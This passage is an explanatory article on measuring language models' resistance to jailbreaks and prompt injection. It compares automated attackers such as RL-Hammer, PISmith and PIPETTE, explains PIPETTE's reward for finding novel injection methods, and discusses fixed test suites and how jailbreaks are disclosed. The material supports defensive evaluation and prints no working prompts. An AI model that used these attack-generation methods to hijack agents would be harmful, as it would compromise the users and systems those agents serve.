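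Anyone can renew the suite by running the procedure again to get different prompts. When Zhang and colleagues did this and excluded all the original prompts, only four of the 45 pairs of models changed places in the ranking. A developer who had trained a model merely to recognise the old prompts would therefore probably gain little on the new suite. The experiment didn't test this directly, since it didn't include a model trained on the old prompts.

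New prompts help less if a model has learned to resist the methods behind them. A hardened version of Llama 3 8B failed on only 7.0% of the prompts, and on 5.6% when the researchers rebuilt the suite without Llama models among the development models. A renewed suite can therefore produce the same low failure rate as an old hand-written one, and that rate is equally weak evidence about new kinds of attack.

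A suite developed on small open models may underestimate how vulnerable today's leading models are, because attacks that work on weak models often fail on robust ones, as happened in Gray Swan's earlier competition. Zhang and colleagues found that adding development models and attack methods made their suite more effective, so it can keep up if its maintainers keep adding newer ones. The new methods still have to come from red-teaming, which the researchers say their suite doesn't replace.

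### Many attacks, few methods

A large collection of successful attacks may contain only a few methods. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that training on a larger collection of attacks left AI agents easier to hijack in three of four tests.

RL-Hammer and PISmith are automated attackers that use reinforcement learning. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* as a simple way to train a model to write prompt injections. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both attackers against two small models on 560 practice tasks and saved every injection that worked. They then trained the models to resist these injections and tested them on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark, using three attacks that the models hadn't seen in training.

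The researchers also built their own attacker, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for finding new attack methods. The table shows the attack success rate for the most effective of the three unseen attacks. Imitation means training the model to copy the actions it takes when there is no injection.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
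|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith collected 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the larger collection was much easier to hijack, with attacks succeeding on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other model. But as Zorz points out, these are small numbers, and the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected model.

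The claim that more attacks produced a weaker defence depends mostly on one result. In the other three comparisons between RL-Hammer and PISmith, the results differ by only one or two tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size, with 1,671 and 1,783 injections, so they hardly test the effect of size.

PIPETTE collected the most injections, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B and 2,112 against Llama-3.1-8B, and its collections produced the strongest defence in all four tests. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself, but He et al. argue that the variety of methods matters more than the number of attacks.

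Measuring variety by wording doesn't work well. RL-Hammer could satisfy a reward for varied text by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences while it kept using the same trick. PIPETTE instead has a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program reduces these descriptions to a short list of basic methods. Another language model then scores from 0 to 1 how fully the list explains a new injection. The extra reward is

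extra reward = 1 − score, if the injection works, and 0 if it doesn't.

A reworded version of a known trick earns almost nothing extra, while a successful injection that uses an unfamiliar method earns close to 1.

The same kind of score measured how well each collection explained a set of injections from other sources. If an attacker kept discovering useful methods, its score should have risen as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

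This supports the explanation that the two older attackers kept repeating themselves. It doesn't prove that variety caused the better defence, because PIPETTE's collections were also larger and the researchers sampled them differently. Training on equal numbers of injections from each collection would be a better test.

The number of successful prompts is a poor measure of how much a red team has discovered. If a company's search produces thousands of prompts that work but they use only ten methods, the company should report ten methods.

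### Why fixed suites remain useful

Fixed suites are cheap to run. At 2 cents per reply, the imaginary company spends $4 on its 200 held-out requests and another $40 on running all ten attacks on them, not counting the cost of the judge. It can afford this after every update, whereas a full round of attack development costs more than $10,000.

A fixed suite also makes changes easier to trace. Automated attacks are sensitive to their settings, so two searches against the same model can give different results. If the prompts stay the same, testers can see which requests began to get unsafe responses after an update. When FAR.AI compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, for example, the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer one, while the number in every other domain stayed about the same or rose. A single overall score could have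 hidden the improvement in biology.

Goel and colleagues suggest that companies set a maximum resilience gap for each type of harm and delay a release that exceeds it. A fixed test suite works well for this because everyone can know the rule in advance.

If the company trains the model on all ten attacks in the suite, a later fall in their success rate is weak evidence that the model resists other attacks. If it trains on seven and holds back three, a fall in the success rate of those three would be better evidence of general improvement. Once the company trains on those three as well, it needs new attacks to hold back.

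Red teams also have to decide how much to publish. Publishing working attacks helps other researchers check the results, but it helps people who want to misuse the models too. FAR.AI removed details from its public report, gave the affected companies the full version before publication and offers it to governments and established researchers on request. Goel and colleagues withheld the names of the models and attack methods, so readers can't use their results to choose a safer model.

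Private disclosure also has problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. To partly address the problem of publication, Goel and colleagues are preparing to share results for families of attacks instead of individual prompts. Developers would then learn which methods to defend against, but attackers would still have to write their own prompts.
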